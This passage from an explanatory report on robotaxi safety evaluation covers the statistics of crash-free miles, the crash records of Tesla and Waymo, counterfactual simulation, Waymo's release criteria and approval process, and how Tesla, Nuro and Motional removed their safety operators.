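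Other studies have not used real robotaxis. Deng and He describe one by Meurer and colleagues, in which 10 people took 33 rides in a car with a hidden human driver. This method, called Wizard of Oz, is good for studying how people react when they think nobody is driving, but the car doesn't make the mistakes a robotaxi would. Lim and colleagues used it with nine people, who wanted an easy way out of the car in an emergency. Gu and colleagues surveyed a much larger sample of 880 people, but recorded which features they would like instead of how they behaved on a ride.

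None of these studies compares the faults that invited riders report with those that the public reports. A company could make this comparison during the changeover by matching both groups' complaints to the cars' logs. It would then know how many faults its invited riders had left unreported.

### Questions for someone judging the programme

- **Who was chosen, and from what pool?** Ask for riders' ages, disabilities and usual trip times, and for how many own the company's products or shares. The number who stopped riding matters as well, because people who disliked the car may have left before anyone surveyed them.
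- **What may riders publish?** Read the agreement itself, including the grounds for ending access. Check whether driverless rides have stricter terms than supervised ones, as Waymo's did in 2020.
- **How does a complaint reach an engineer?** Pick one and ask the company to trace it from the app to the car's log, and then to the person who decided what to do. A two-star rating doesn't tell an engineer when the car braked, but a button that marks the moment would.
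- **Can bystanders complain?** They need a number they can read on the car and someone to contact. Austin has a dashboard for autonomous-vehicle incidents, mentioned in Fox Business' *Tesla's newly launched robotaxi service experiences driving issues, traffic problems* (2025), but the company still needs its own way to match a report to a car.
- **What triggers wider access?** Waymo said in 2018 that it would admit more people as it added vehicles and places. Cruise would do so as more cars became available, according to Fortune (2022), and Zoox gave a similar explanation for its waitlist. These are reasons of supply. The companies may also have had internal safety tests, so ask what result would have kept the next group of riders out, and who had the authority to enforce it.

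## Estimating safety from supervised miles

Before a company removes the safety operator, it has to estimate how often the system would crash without one. Most of its evidence comes from supervised miles, which are hard to interpret because serious crashes are so rare that their absence over many miles proves little, and because operators prevent some of the crashes the company needs to count.

### The zero-event rule

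Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a crash, and its true crash rate is r per mile. If the rate is constant and crashes happen independently, the chance of a crash-free run is e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn is 2.996, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. At any higher rate, the fleet would have had less than a 5% chance of avoiding a crash.

After 50,000 crash-free miles, a company can rule out only rates above one crash per 16,700 miles. To show that its cars crash less than once every 200,000 miles, it needs 600,000 miles without a crash. Ten cars each driving 100 miles a day would take 600 days to cover that distance.

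Systems that are safer than the target often fail this test. A system that crashes once every 600,000 miles on average has a third of the target crash rate, but it has only a 37% chance of completing 600,000 miles without a crash. A company that has a crash can keep driving, but it then needs more miles to show that its system meets the target.

| Crashes so far | Number that replaces 3 in the rule | Miles needed to show fewer than one per 200,000 |
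|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 600,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 950,000 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 1.3 million |
| 5 | 10.5 | 2.1 million |

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this reasoning to road deaths. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They calculated that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

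The rule assumes that every mile carries the same risk. A major software update or a new district breaks that assumption, so strictly speaking the company should start counting again. It can argue, though, that the older miles are still partly relevant. The company also has to decide what counts as a crash before it looks at the results.

In July 2026 Tesla's vice president of AI software said its cars had driven more than 380,000 miles without a safety monitor and without a "notable" incident, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. If "notable" had been defined in advance, this record would rule out rates above one notable incident per 127,000 miles. But he added that any reported incidents involved others hitting stationary Tesla cars, so the company had evidently decided not to count those as notable.

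By 18 October the driverless total had reached 3.1 million miles. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* reports that Tesla claimed to have had no crashes of three kinds and estimated how many of each kind human drivers would have had over the same distance. The last column applies the zero-event rule to those estimates.

| Outcome | Tesla's count | Tesla's estimate for human drivers | Highest rate consistent with zero |
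|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with an injury | 0 | 9.1 | 33% of the human rate |
| Crash with an airbag deployment | 0 | 4.1 | 73% of the human rate |
| Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | 0 | 0.52 | Nearly six times the human rate |

The injury result is meaningful if Tesla's estimate is right. Human drivers would have had a 59% chance of hitting no pedestrians or cyclists over that distance, so the lack of such collisions is not meaningful.

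Tesla's injury count also counts only collisions in which the robotaxi struck first. It left out a crash in which another vehicle pushed an SUV into a stopped robotaxi and someone went to hospital. The comparison is fair only if the estimate for human drivers leaves out similar crashes.

### Tesla's crash reports from Austin

Tesla's earlier service in Austin had crashes while using safety monitors. A federal order requires companies to report such crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) counted 14 reports by February 2026. Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, estimated that the service's cars had driven 800,000 miles by mid-January, or one crash per 57,000 miles.

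With only 14 crashes, chance alone makes this estimate imprecise. Assuming that crashes follow a Poisson distribution, the 95% interval runs from one crash per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000.

The mileage is uncertain too. Gioino based her estimate on about 700,000 "paid miles" through November. If that figure excludes trips to collect passengers, the true distance was longer and the crash rate lower. The difference could be large, since at least nine of the 17 contacts Tesla had reported by March happened with no passenger aboard.

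For almost a year, outsiders could not tell what had happened in these crashes because Tesla withheld the written narrative in every report as confidential business information. It was the only robotaxi company to do so. Tesla argued that competitors could use the narratives to assess its progress, which would harm it financially. In May 2026 it refiled the reports with the narratives visible, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*.

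*Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) attributes the contact to other road users in eight of the 17 reports, to the automated system in seven and to remote drivers in two. In one of the eight, a bus scraped a waiting robotaxi with its bicycle rack. The automated system's seven contacts included hitting a metal chain across a car-park entrance and reversing into a pole at 1 mph. The fastest was at 27 mph, when a dog ran into the road.

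The mileage estimate ends in mid-January, so it matches only the first 14 reports. In the three later incidents, a remotely driven robotaxi made contact with a barricade, and other drivers rear-ended a stopped robotaxi on two occasions. The rates below exclude these three.

| Contacts counted | Number | Miles per contact | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 14 | 57,000 | 34,000 to 105,000 |
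| By the automated system | 7 | 114,000 | 55,000 to 284,000 |
| By the system or a remote driver | 8 | 100,000 | 51,000 to 232,000 |
| By other road users | 6 | 133,000 | 61,000 to 363,000 |

Some cases could go in a different row. Alvarez assigned the dog case to the automated system, although the car had slowed and steered away. When an SUV rear-ended a robotaxi that was creeping forward at 2 mph while giving way, he assigned the collision to other road users. The monitor later reported pain and sought a medical evaluation. Electrek questioned whether overcautious driving makes such collisions more likely.

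The sorting also depends on accounts that Tesla wrote, which may be unreliable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* reports that a language model using companies' narratives from the federal crash data identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of the 26 crashes where separately recorded contact points showed that it was.

Anyone using these figures should check them against NHTSA's own file, where each report has a number. Electrek and Alvarez disagree even about when a car with a punctured tyre hit a kerb (report 13647). One lists the crash in December and the other in January.

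NHTSA's separate file for driver-assistance crashes is also worth checking, because it can include crashes that are missing from the robotaxi reports. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight US crashes in two months* reports that four crashes of Tesla's Cybercab in September 2026, all with a test driver aboard, appeared only in the driver-assistance file. One was at 53 mph on a highway. Tesla withheld the narratives of all four.

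### Why police-reported crashes are a poor comparison

Gioino compared the crash rate of Tesla's robotaxis with two figures for human drivers. Tesla's vehicle safety report gave one minor collision per 229,000 miles, and she cited NHTSA for one crash per 500,000 miles. The robotaxis crashed about four times as often as people based on the first figure and about eight times as often based on the second.

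The federal order covers contacts that few drivers would report to anyone. For *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), three researchers at the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) read the narratives of 736 crashes involving Level 4 cars between 2021 and 2024. They asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each crash if the car had not carried expensive sensors and a company's name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22%.

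That percentage may not apply to Tesla's reports, because NHTSA raised the reporting threshold for minor damage on 16 June 2025, six days before Tesla's launch. Reports after that date should include fewer trivial collisions.

Many crashes involving human drivers also go unreported. Teoh and colleagues cite an estimate that people failed to report more than half of all US crashes in 2019 and about a third of injury crashes.

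The 500,000-mile figure probably also counts crashes rather than the vehicles involved in them, which would make human drivers look much safer than they are. According to Waymo's Safety Impact page, the US had 5.9 million police-reported crashes in 2022, or one per 540,000 miles, but they involved 10.5 million vehicles, so the average vehicle was in a crash every 304,000 miles. A robotaxi company counts how often its own vehicles crash, so its rate should be compared with the 304,000-mile figure.

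Teoh and colleagues offer a better benchmark for Austin. Human drivers there had 3.48 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2024, excluding freeways, or about 2.8 per 800,000 miles. If three of Tesla's 14 contacts were serious enough for a police report, its rate was about the same as the human drivers' rate. Seven such contacts would have been needed to show, at the usual 95% level, that the robotaxis did worse.

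The narratives mostly describe slow scrapes and bumps, so seven seems unlikely. But the record doesn't show that Tesla's system matched human drivers, because a monitor was there to stop the car.

### The crashes a supervisor prevents

A supervised crash rate measures the system and the supervisor together, because it leaves out the crashes that the supervisor prevented. Electrek pointed out in 2025 that there was no data on how often Tesla's monitors had prevented crashes.

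The effect could be large. Monitors could have done little about the six contacts in which other road users hit the robotaxi, because it was usually stationary, but they may have prevented contacts that the automated system would otherwise have made. The table shows how the number of reports would rise from 14 if different numbers of these prevented contacts had occurred.

| Prevented contacts for each contact by the automated system | Total without monitors | Miles per contact |
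|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 57,000 |
| 1 | 21 | 38,000 |
| 3 | 35 | 23,000 |
| 9 | 77 | 10,000 |

Nothing in the 14 reports indicates which row is right. The company can find out only by studying what the monitors did.

The crashes missing from the supervised record may also be the worst ones, because an attentive supervisor is more likely to react to an oncoming truck than to a kerb behind a reversing car. The record would then understate serious collisions more than minor scrapes.

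### Simulating what would have happened

Companies can estimate the prevented crashes with counterfactual simulation, which models what would have happened if the operator had not intervened. Waymo published an early and unusually detailed example in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, using its 2019 testing around Phoenix. The analysis had four steps.

1. Engineers gave the driving software the car's position, speed and sensor recordings from just before the operator took over. They used the version that was running that day and simulated where it would have driven over the next few seconds.
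2. They checked whether the simulated car would have overlapped with the recorded path of anyone nearby.
3. If it did, they replaced the other person's recorded path with a simulated reaction. Without this step, a following driver who had no reason to slow down in reality would drive straight into a simulated car that braked.
4. If the two still touched, they estimated the severity from the impact speed, the angle and what the car had hit.

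The data covered 6.1 million miles with operators aboard and 65,000 driverless miles.

| Expected severity | On the road | In simulation |
|---|---|---|
| No injury expected | 14 | 16 |
| Injury possible, no airbag deployment | 1 | 8 |
| Airbag deployment, actual or expected | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

Two of the 29 simulated contacts had also happened on the road, but Waymo counted them as simulated because the simulation predicted a worse outcome. One of the 18 contacts not counted as simulated happened without an operator. The supervised cars therefore had 19 real contacts, or one per 321,000 miles. Including the other simulated contacts, they had 46, or one per 133,000 miles. Counting only real contacts would have understated the rate by a factor of 2.4.

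The supervised cars had two contacts on the road severe enough to set off an airbag in any vehicle, and the simulations added five, so the factor was 3.5. These numbers are small, but they fit the idea that operators prevent a larger share of the worst crashes than of milder ones.

Waymo attributed nearly all the contacts to mistakes by others, including all eight that were severe enough to set off an airbag. These contacts should still be counted, because a driverless car would share the road with the same people.

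The results depend heavily on how the simulated people behave. Waymo based its models on recordings of real collisions and near misses, with limits on how quickly people react and how hard they brake. But the models are proprietary, so outsiders can't test how the count would change if the simulated people reacted half a second later.

In one simulation, another driver drove the wrong way in the robotaxi's lane late at night. The robotaxi stopped, and the other car hit it at 29 mph. Waymo assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to react, based on their driving up to that point. An alert driver might have swerved, in which case no contact would have been counted.

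Each model also simulated only one reaction to each situation. If 100 takeovers each had a 30% chance of ending in a crash, 30 would have crashed on average, but a model that always predicts the most likely outcome would predict no crashes. Waymo acknowledged that it could have used probabilities and said it chose the simpler method for transparency. It called such simulations informative but not definitive.

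The driverless miles were too few to check the simulations. One crash in 65,000 miles gives a 95% interval for the crash rate from one per 12,000 miles to one per 2.6 million. Waymo also extended the period covered to September 2020 to include that crash, so the estimated rate may be too high.

Someone judging a rollout should ask for the number of contacts on the road, the number in simulation, and a repeat of the simulations with slower human reactions. If a modest change in reaction time doubles the number of crashes, the company's estimate is not reliable enough to justify removing the operator.

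### Why disengagement rates mislead

The best-known figure from supervised testing is miles per disengagement. Since 2014, California has required companies to report each year how often safety drivers took control because of a technology failure or other concern. The California DMV said its permit holders covered more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025.

Most disengagements have little to do with crashes. Waymo found no simulated contact after more than 99.9% of the disengagements in its Phoenix data. It found contact after at least 27, so there must have been more than 27,000 disengagements, or at least one every 226 miles. Waymo counted every switch out of automated driving, which is broader than California's definition and another reason to be careful when comparing companies.

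The rate also depends on what a company tells its drivers to do. One company might tell them to take over at the first doubt, while another might tell them to wait.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per disengagement | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Share that would have ended in a crash | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Miles per prevented crash | 1 million | 400,000 |

Company B looks 20 times better on disengagements, but its system would crash two and a half times as often without a driver. Its drivers also have less time to prevent each crash. If the public ranks companies by disengagements, it rewards the more dangerous instruction. A company can also improve its disengagement figure by testing on easier roads.

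Disengagement counts omit the errors that nobody caught, which are the ones that lead to crashes. They are still useful inside a company. If the routes, the instructions and the drivers' training stay the same, a sudden rise in disengagements after a software update is a good reason to investigate. Engineers can also use each takeover as the starting point for a simulation.

### Waymo's driverless record

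Once cars run without an operator, the company can count crashes directly. Waymo's Safety Impact page covers 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. This is nearly the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated, but Waymo does not report deaths separately from serious injuries.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
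|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Waymo counts a crash if anyone involved was hurt, including people outside its car. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the car, because police data don't include uninvolved vehicles. This makes the comparison with police data consistent, but it would leave out an injury to a cyclist who fell while avoiding a robotaxi.

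The reductions are less precise than they look. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. If the human rate is treated as exact, the 95% interval for the reduction is 85% to 99%. For crashes with any injury, the figures imply about 183, against 1,024 for human drivers, and the interval is 79% to 85%.

Results for single cities can mislead. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious injuries for both Los Angeles and Atlanta, because it had none in either. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about 10 over the same distance, so by the zero-event rule Waymo's rate was at least 70% lower. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about 1.9, so even a fleet no safer than them would have had a 15% chance of having none.

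The papers behind the method are peer-reviewed, and Waymo employees wrote most of them. Waymo publishes its mileage and the federal report number of each crash, so others can repeat the calculations, but they still have to rely on Waymo for the mileage and the descriptions of its crashes.

Teoh and colleagues made the best independent check so far, in a preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed. They compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024 with human driving in the same urban areas, excluding freeways. They found 64 Waymo crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, or 1.28 per million miles. The human rate was 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

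Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. They were also rear-ended 40% less often, but that difference could be due to chance.

The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but this is very weak evidence. Collision Repair Mag reports that it rests on about 555,000 miles, which amounts to just two crashes at Waymo's rate.

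Safety estimates depend heavily on the human crash rate used for comparison. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Waymo adjusts its rate for underreporting, and the same adjustment would raise Teoh and colleagues' rate to about 1.9. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from geography. Waymo uses county data and gives more weight to the places where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues averaged across a wider urban area.

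Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco is 0.67 per million miles, which is 90% below its chosen benchmark but about 64% below the corrected IIHS figure. Weighting the benchmark toward dense districts is reasonable, because they have more crashes and the robotaxis spend much of their time there. But a large part of the claimed reduction in that city depends on this weighting, so both comparisons are useful.

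Empty cars also lower the number of injuries, which is a benefit but not evidence of better driving. Nobody was inside the Waymo car in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, whereas a human-driven car always has at least a driver. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* estimated that, across all robotaxi companies, occupancy explained about 42% of the gap with human drivers in the share of crashes with an injury.

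Beating the human average, which includes drunk and distracted drivers, is easier than matching the "nominal safe driver" that Waymo sought as a benchmark in 2020.

None of this evidence applies to other companies' cars. Because other companies published little or no mileage data, Teoh and colleagues could calculate a rate only for Waymo. They want NHTSA to require companies to report mileage by month and location, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately.

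## Removing the supervisor from the car

Once a company has estimated how often its cars would crash without a safety operator, someone has to decide whether that is safe enough. The estimate alone can't settle this, because supervised miles leave wide uncertainty and don't cover problems such as a lost phone signal or a door that a passenger leaves open. Companies therefore prepare a safety case. *Building a credible case for safety*, by Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, defines this as a formal explanation, with supporting evidence, of how a company determines that its system is safe enough for public roads without a human driver.

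### A safety case, step by step

A company might want to run ten cars without safety operators, carrying only employees, in daylight, on streets with speed limits of up to 35 mph.

Removing the supervisor starts with a claim that a specific version of the system, in, say, ten cars on specific streets, will not create an unreasonable risk. The claim specifies the version and the number of cars because a software update or a larger fleet could change the risk. The company also has to define "unreasonable." *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) distinguishes global criteria from scenario-based ones. A global criterion might be a crash rate over all driving, while a scenario-based one might cover what happens when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van. A company needs both because a good average can hide a situation that the car handles badly.

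The argument divides the claim into smaller ones that people can check. In the public outline of its safety case, Waymo (2023) sorts hazards into three layers. Architectural hazards come from the equipment, such as a failed sensor. Behavioural hazards come from bad driving decisions when the equipment is working. Operational hazards come from running the service, such as remote staff giving bad advice or a mechanic missing a worn brake. In the ten-car example, the company would have to argue separately that a car can stop safely after a computer fails, that it gives way to pedestrians, and that someone can reach a stranded employee.

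Each of these smaller claims needs evidence. To show that the car gives way to pedestrians, the company might use track tests with dummies, simulations of every takeover near a pedestrian, and supervised driving on the same streets. Reviewers should then look for defeaters, which are reasons the evidence might not support the claim. For instance, if the simulations assumed a dry road, they don't show that a real car would have stopped in the rain.

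Some risk remains even if the evidence is good. The company can fix the weaknesses it knows about or keep the cars out of situations that expose them, but some dangers will still be undiscovered. The rate at which testers find new ones helps estimate how many remain. If testers found a dozen new kinds of dangerous situation in the last month, there are probably many more.

The company can also estimate how many injury crashes to expect from the remaining risk. If it can't rule out a rate of one injury crash per 500,000 miles, and its ten cars cover 30,000 miles in a month, it should expect 0.06 injury crashes that month at that rate.

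Finally, a named person or board accepts the remaining risk or refuses to. The approval should cover only the claim as written, so the company would need a new approval before letting the cars drive at night.

### Waymo's criteria for a release

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out twelve criteria that Waymo applies before it releases a version of its system for driverless use. Waymo applies them again for major software updates, new areas and new vehicle types, according to its *Safe to Deploy* (2025).

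| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, gaps in the design and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and how much harm could follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes a measurable test for each requirement |
| Collision avoidance testing | How it handles conflicts that other road users start, compared with a model driver |
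| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles at each severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Bad stops, slow driving and cars that staff have to retrieve |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law, in test scenarios and in ordinary driving |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour close to pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity assessment | Situations likely to cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
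| Conservative severity estimates | Bugs, each rated by its worst plausible outcome |
| Risk management | Individual risks that remain above "very low", each with a deadline |
| Field safety | Whether staff can spot new hazards in service and suspend rides if necessary |

The model driver in the collision avoidance tests is unimpaired and already looking at the hazard. Waymo predicts collision risk by combining real crashes and near misses with counterfactual simulations like those it published in 2020.

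Impeded progress matters much more once the operator leaves the car, because a car that stops in a bad place can then block a lane until help arrives. Waymo sets target rates for these events and separately assesses stops near high-speed roads.

Some of the criteria concern the company's work more than the car's driving. For system safety, for example, staff must complete the planned analyses and verify the resulting requirements. A company could do all this and still have a car that drives badly, so these criteria are useful only alongside those that measure performance.

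Favarò and colleagues leave out the numerical targets. They argue that industry and regulators should agree on minimum benchmarks, but only after discussing more precisely how to measure the remaining risk. Outsiders can therefore see what Waymo measures but not how good the results must be, and another company could adopt all twelve criteria with much lower targets.

### Who can refuse a release

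At Waymo, the expert responsible for each assessment method reports on how the proposed release performed and recommends targets. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The company's Safety Board then makes the decision and is accountable for it.

The board also approves the targets before each evaluation begins, which should make it harder to lower them after a disappointing result. But no criterion automatically outranks the others. Favarò and colleagues explain that a single failing indicator rarely shows that the risk is unreasonable, although single events have blocked deployments or led Waymo to restrict them.

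This discretion is sensible when one of the measures is faulty, but it could also help a board excuse a bad result. Anyone judging the process should ask which targets the last approved release missed and why the board accepted those misses.

The board can attach conditions to its approval, such as excluding operation in denser fog, sending the software to part of the fleet first, capping the fleet's total mileage, and allowing more of those miles in one city than in another. The mileage cap serves the same purpose as the ten-car limit in the example above.

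At Waymo, different people write the safety case and run the assessment methods, and another internal reviewer checks for bias. But everyone in this process works for the company and probably feels pressure to meet its launch dates. In some places, a regulator can also block the removal of the supervisor by withholding a permit.

### An outside test at the University of Michigan

Researchers at the University of Michigan have designed a black-box safety assessment, which testers can run without knowing how the car's software works. It consists of a Behavioral Competency Test and a Driving Intelligence Test (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*).

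The Behavioral Competency Test resembles a driving test for people. The version the researchers ran has 14 tasks, such as turning left across traffic or responding to a car that cuts in. For the cut-in task, they took 11,701 examples from recorded traffic and worked out how hard a car would have to brake in different situations. They chose 36 cases, favoring difficult ones, and ran each three times. A collision in any run fails the task, and failing any task fails the whole test.

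The Driving Intelligence Test runs the system through whole trips in simulated traffic to estimate its crash rate. Crashes are so rare that simulating ordinary driving would be inefficient, so the test makes dangerous behaviour more common and then corrects for it, a method called importance sampling. Suppose other drivers normally cut in dangerously in one encounter out of 10,000, and the simulator raises this to one in 10. Each crash that follows a dangerous cut-in then counts as a thousandth of a crash. In general, each crash is weighted by p/q, where p is the probability of the traffic situation in ordinary driving and q is its probability in the test.

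The estimate depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is. The simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's crash records, and the mix of crash types was also similar. But the researchers had no real data on traffic density and speeds to compare with the simulation.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tried the assessment on Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system. The system drove in simulation, in daylight and dry weather, on streets with a 30-mph limit, and passed six of the 14 tasks. The table shows some of the results.

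| Task | Runs that ended in a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to a car that cuts in | 0% | Pass |
| Responding to a person at a crosswalk | 0% | Pass |
| Making an unprotected left turn | 2.6% | Fail |
| Merging into a roundabout | 6.7% | Fail |
| Making a right turn | 32% | Fail |
| Responding to a left-turning vehicle | 56% | Fail |
| Responding to an oncoming vehicle that enters the lane | 71% | Fail |
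| Responding to a person crossing away from a crosswalk | 79% | Fail |

The percentages matter as well as the pass-or-fail marks, because a "fail" can mean a collision in 2.6% of runs or in 79%. In the two tasks with pedestrians, Autoware never hit anyone at a crosswalk but usually hit people who crossed elsewhere. Uber's software had a similar weakness before the Tempe crash.

In the Driving Intelligence Test, Autoware crashed about once every 332 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. At Autoware's rate, a car driving 100 miles a day would crash about twice a week.

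An earlier version of the work, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), reports six passes in the abstract but eight in the introduction. The 2026 paper reports six throughout.

None of this is evidence about a commercial robotaxi. Liu and colleagues chose Autoware because researchers can easily get it, and they acknowledge that it may not match Waymo. They also tested a Tesla Model 3 with FSD version 12.5.5, a privately available driver-assistance product, on the university's test track. It passed both tasks they tried, but two tasks are far too few to judge it.

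The study shows that outsiders can find faults without seeing the software. Autoware stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, and its developers fixed the problem after the researchers reported it. A robotaxi company could submit its system to the same tests before removing the operator. It would still need separate evidence about equipment failures and remote staff, because the tests cover only the driving decisions of a system that is otherwise working.

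### Tesla's first cars without monitors

Much less is public about how Tesla decides when to remove the safety monitor. On 22 January 2026, seven months after the service opened, it began carrying passengers without a monitor in a few Austin cars while keeping monitors in others.

On an earnings call six days later, Musk said that Tesla was being cautious and giving priority to avoiding injuries and serious accidents, according to MarketBeat. This was the closest Tesla came to stating a criterion, but he gave no threshold, so an outsider can't tell what result would have persuaded Tesla to keep the monitors.

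Musk described the first rides without monitors as "randomly selected paid rides." If he meant this literally, Tesla could have fairly compared cars with and without monitors, because neither group would have had easier trips. But passengers chosen at random have not volunteered for the extra risk. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of these rides was unclear, so nobody outside the company could make the comparison.

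On the same call, Musk addressed the cars that people had seen following the robotaxis. According to the transcript in AllMind AI's *Q4 2025 Tesla Inc Earnings Call*, he thought that as of "maybe yesterday or so" Tesla no longer had "a chase car or anything like that." This indirectly confirms that Tesla had used following cars and implies that it did so for only about five days. Musk did not say what the employees in those cars could do.

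### Nuro, Lucid and Uber in the Bay Area

Nuro, Lucid and Uber moved more slowly. They had been testing with safety drivers since December 2025, according to Engadget's *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis*. Uber employees began riding in April 2026, with safety drivers at the wheel. Electrek reported that in May Nuro received a California permit for driverless testing in two counties, day or night, at up to 45 mph.

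The permit allowed the companies to remove the supervisor, but they waited another six months before starting driverless road tests on 24 November. The tests began in Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale, with Uber employees due to ride next.

Nuro based its decision to remove the supervisor on road tests, large-scale simulation and trials at its closed course in Las Vegas, according to Infobae's *Uber empezó a probar robotaxis sin nadie al volante* (2026). On the course, empty cars handled pedestrians crossing the road and drivers who failed to give way. Testing empty cars there is a good intermediate step because nobody on board can intervene, but the company can still control who is nearby.

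Infobae reports that the cars in the driverless tests have newer hardware and software than those that ran with operators, so some of the evidence from supervised testing comes from a different configuration. Nuro would need to show that the changes didn't make anything worse, for example by simulating the new version in the situations where operators took over from the old one.

The public launch slipped from late 2026 to the first quarter of 2027. Nuro's chief operating officer, Andrew Chapin, said the company needed to refine the product and complete its final permits, and called the delay insubstantial. Being able to postpone a launch makes it easier for a company to refuse a release.

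### Motional in Las Vegas

Motional moved from supervised public rides in March 2026 to driverless ones on 2 December. Dnistran reported in *Hyundai's Robotaxi Service Is Now Fully Driverless* that the new service ran only from noon to 10 p.m. each day. BOL News' *Hyundai-backed Motional launches its first driverless Uber robotaxi service in Las Vegas* put the fleet at about 24 cars, while CNA reported fewer than a dozen.

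The company had already run cars without anyone at the wheel. Motional (2021) announced driverless tests in Las Vegas that February, after TÜV SÜD had endorsed its cars for operation with an empty driver's seat. Motional also said that employees had spent more than 100,000 hours on the safety evaluation.

That history offers limited reassurance because the 2021 endorsement concerned an earlier system. Motional later paused its rollout to redesign the technology around large AI models. The hours measure how much work people did, but a reader would also need to know what they found.

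| | Tesla, Austin | Nuro, Lucid and Uber, Bay Area | Motional, Las Vegas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator first absent | 22 January 2026 | 24 November 2026 | 2 December 2026, for the current service |
| Supervised period | Seven months of passenger rides | Nearly a year of tests, with employee rides from April | Almost nine months of public rides |
| First passengers | Paying customers, chosen at random | Uber employees, after tests without passengers | Uber customers who accept a driverless car |
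| Reported precautions | Following cars for a few days; monitors kept in other cars | Empty-car trials on a closed course | Small fleet, short hours and a limited area |

Nuro's order protects passengers most, because employees can ride after the first faults have been found. It does little to protect pedestrians, who are near the cars from the first day. Testing empty cars also can't show what happens when a passenger unbuckles or refuses to get out, which Tesla and Motional will have learned sooner.

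Motional's passengers can choose a human driver instead of a driverless car. This is a practical form of consent, provided the app makes clear that nobody will be in the front seat.

The length of the supervised period is a poor way to rank the three companies, because seven months with ten cars produce much less evidence than seven months with 100. None of the three has published a safety case that would show how it used the time.

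### What replaces the operator

A safety operator does several jobs, and companies divide them up when that person leaves.

| The operator's job | Who does it afterwards |
|---|---|
| Brake or steer when the system misses a hazard | Nobody; the system has to cope |
| Tell a confused car how to proceed | A remote assistant |
| Move a stuck car out of the way | A remote driver, if the company uses them, or a roadside crew |
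| Close a door or clear something off a sensor | A passenger or a roadside crew |
| Help a worried passenger | Support staff, by phone or through the car's screen |
| Deal with police or firefighters | Remote staff, then a roadside crew |

The safety case has to be strong because of the top row. A person outside the car is very unlikely to notice a missed pedestrian and stop the car in time, especially while looking after other cars. Remote support mostly deals with cars that have already stopped.

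Employees in a following car can see how the robotaxi behaves in traffic, shield it from behind if it gets stuck, and reach it within a minute. They can't prevent a crash unless they can stop the robotaxi remotely. Each robotaxi also needs at least one extra car and driver. NHTSA (2026) estimated in October that there were 1,000 Tesla robotaxis, and following all of them would take another 1,000 cars, so this precaution is realistic only for the first few robotaxis.

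Remote assistants can serve a larger fleet because the driving system keeps control and each request is short. A delay of a second or two usually matters little, since the car can wait. But this depends on the car detecting that it needs help. A car that misclassifies a closed lane as open may drive into it without requesting help.

Roadside crews fix problems that software and advice can't, such as a flat tyre, but they are slow to arrive. A crew six miles away that averages 20 mph needs 18 minutes, and the car may be blocking a lane the whole time.

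### Delay, view and lost connections

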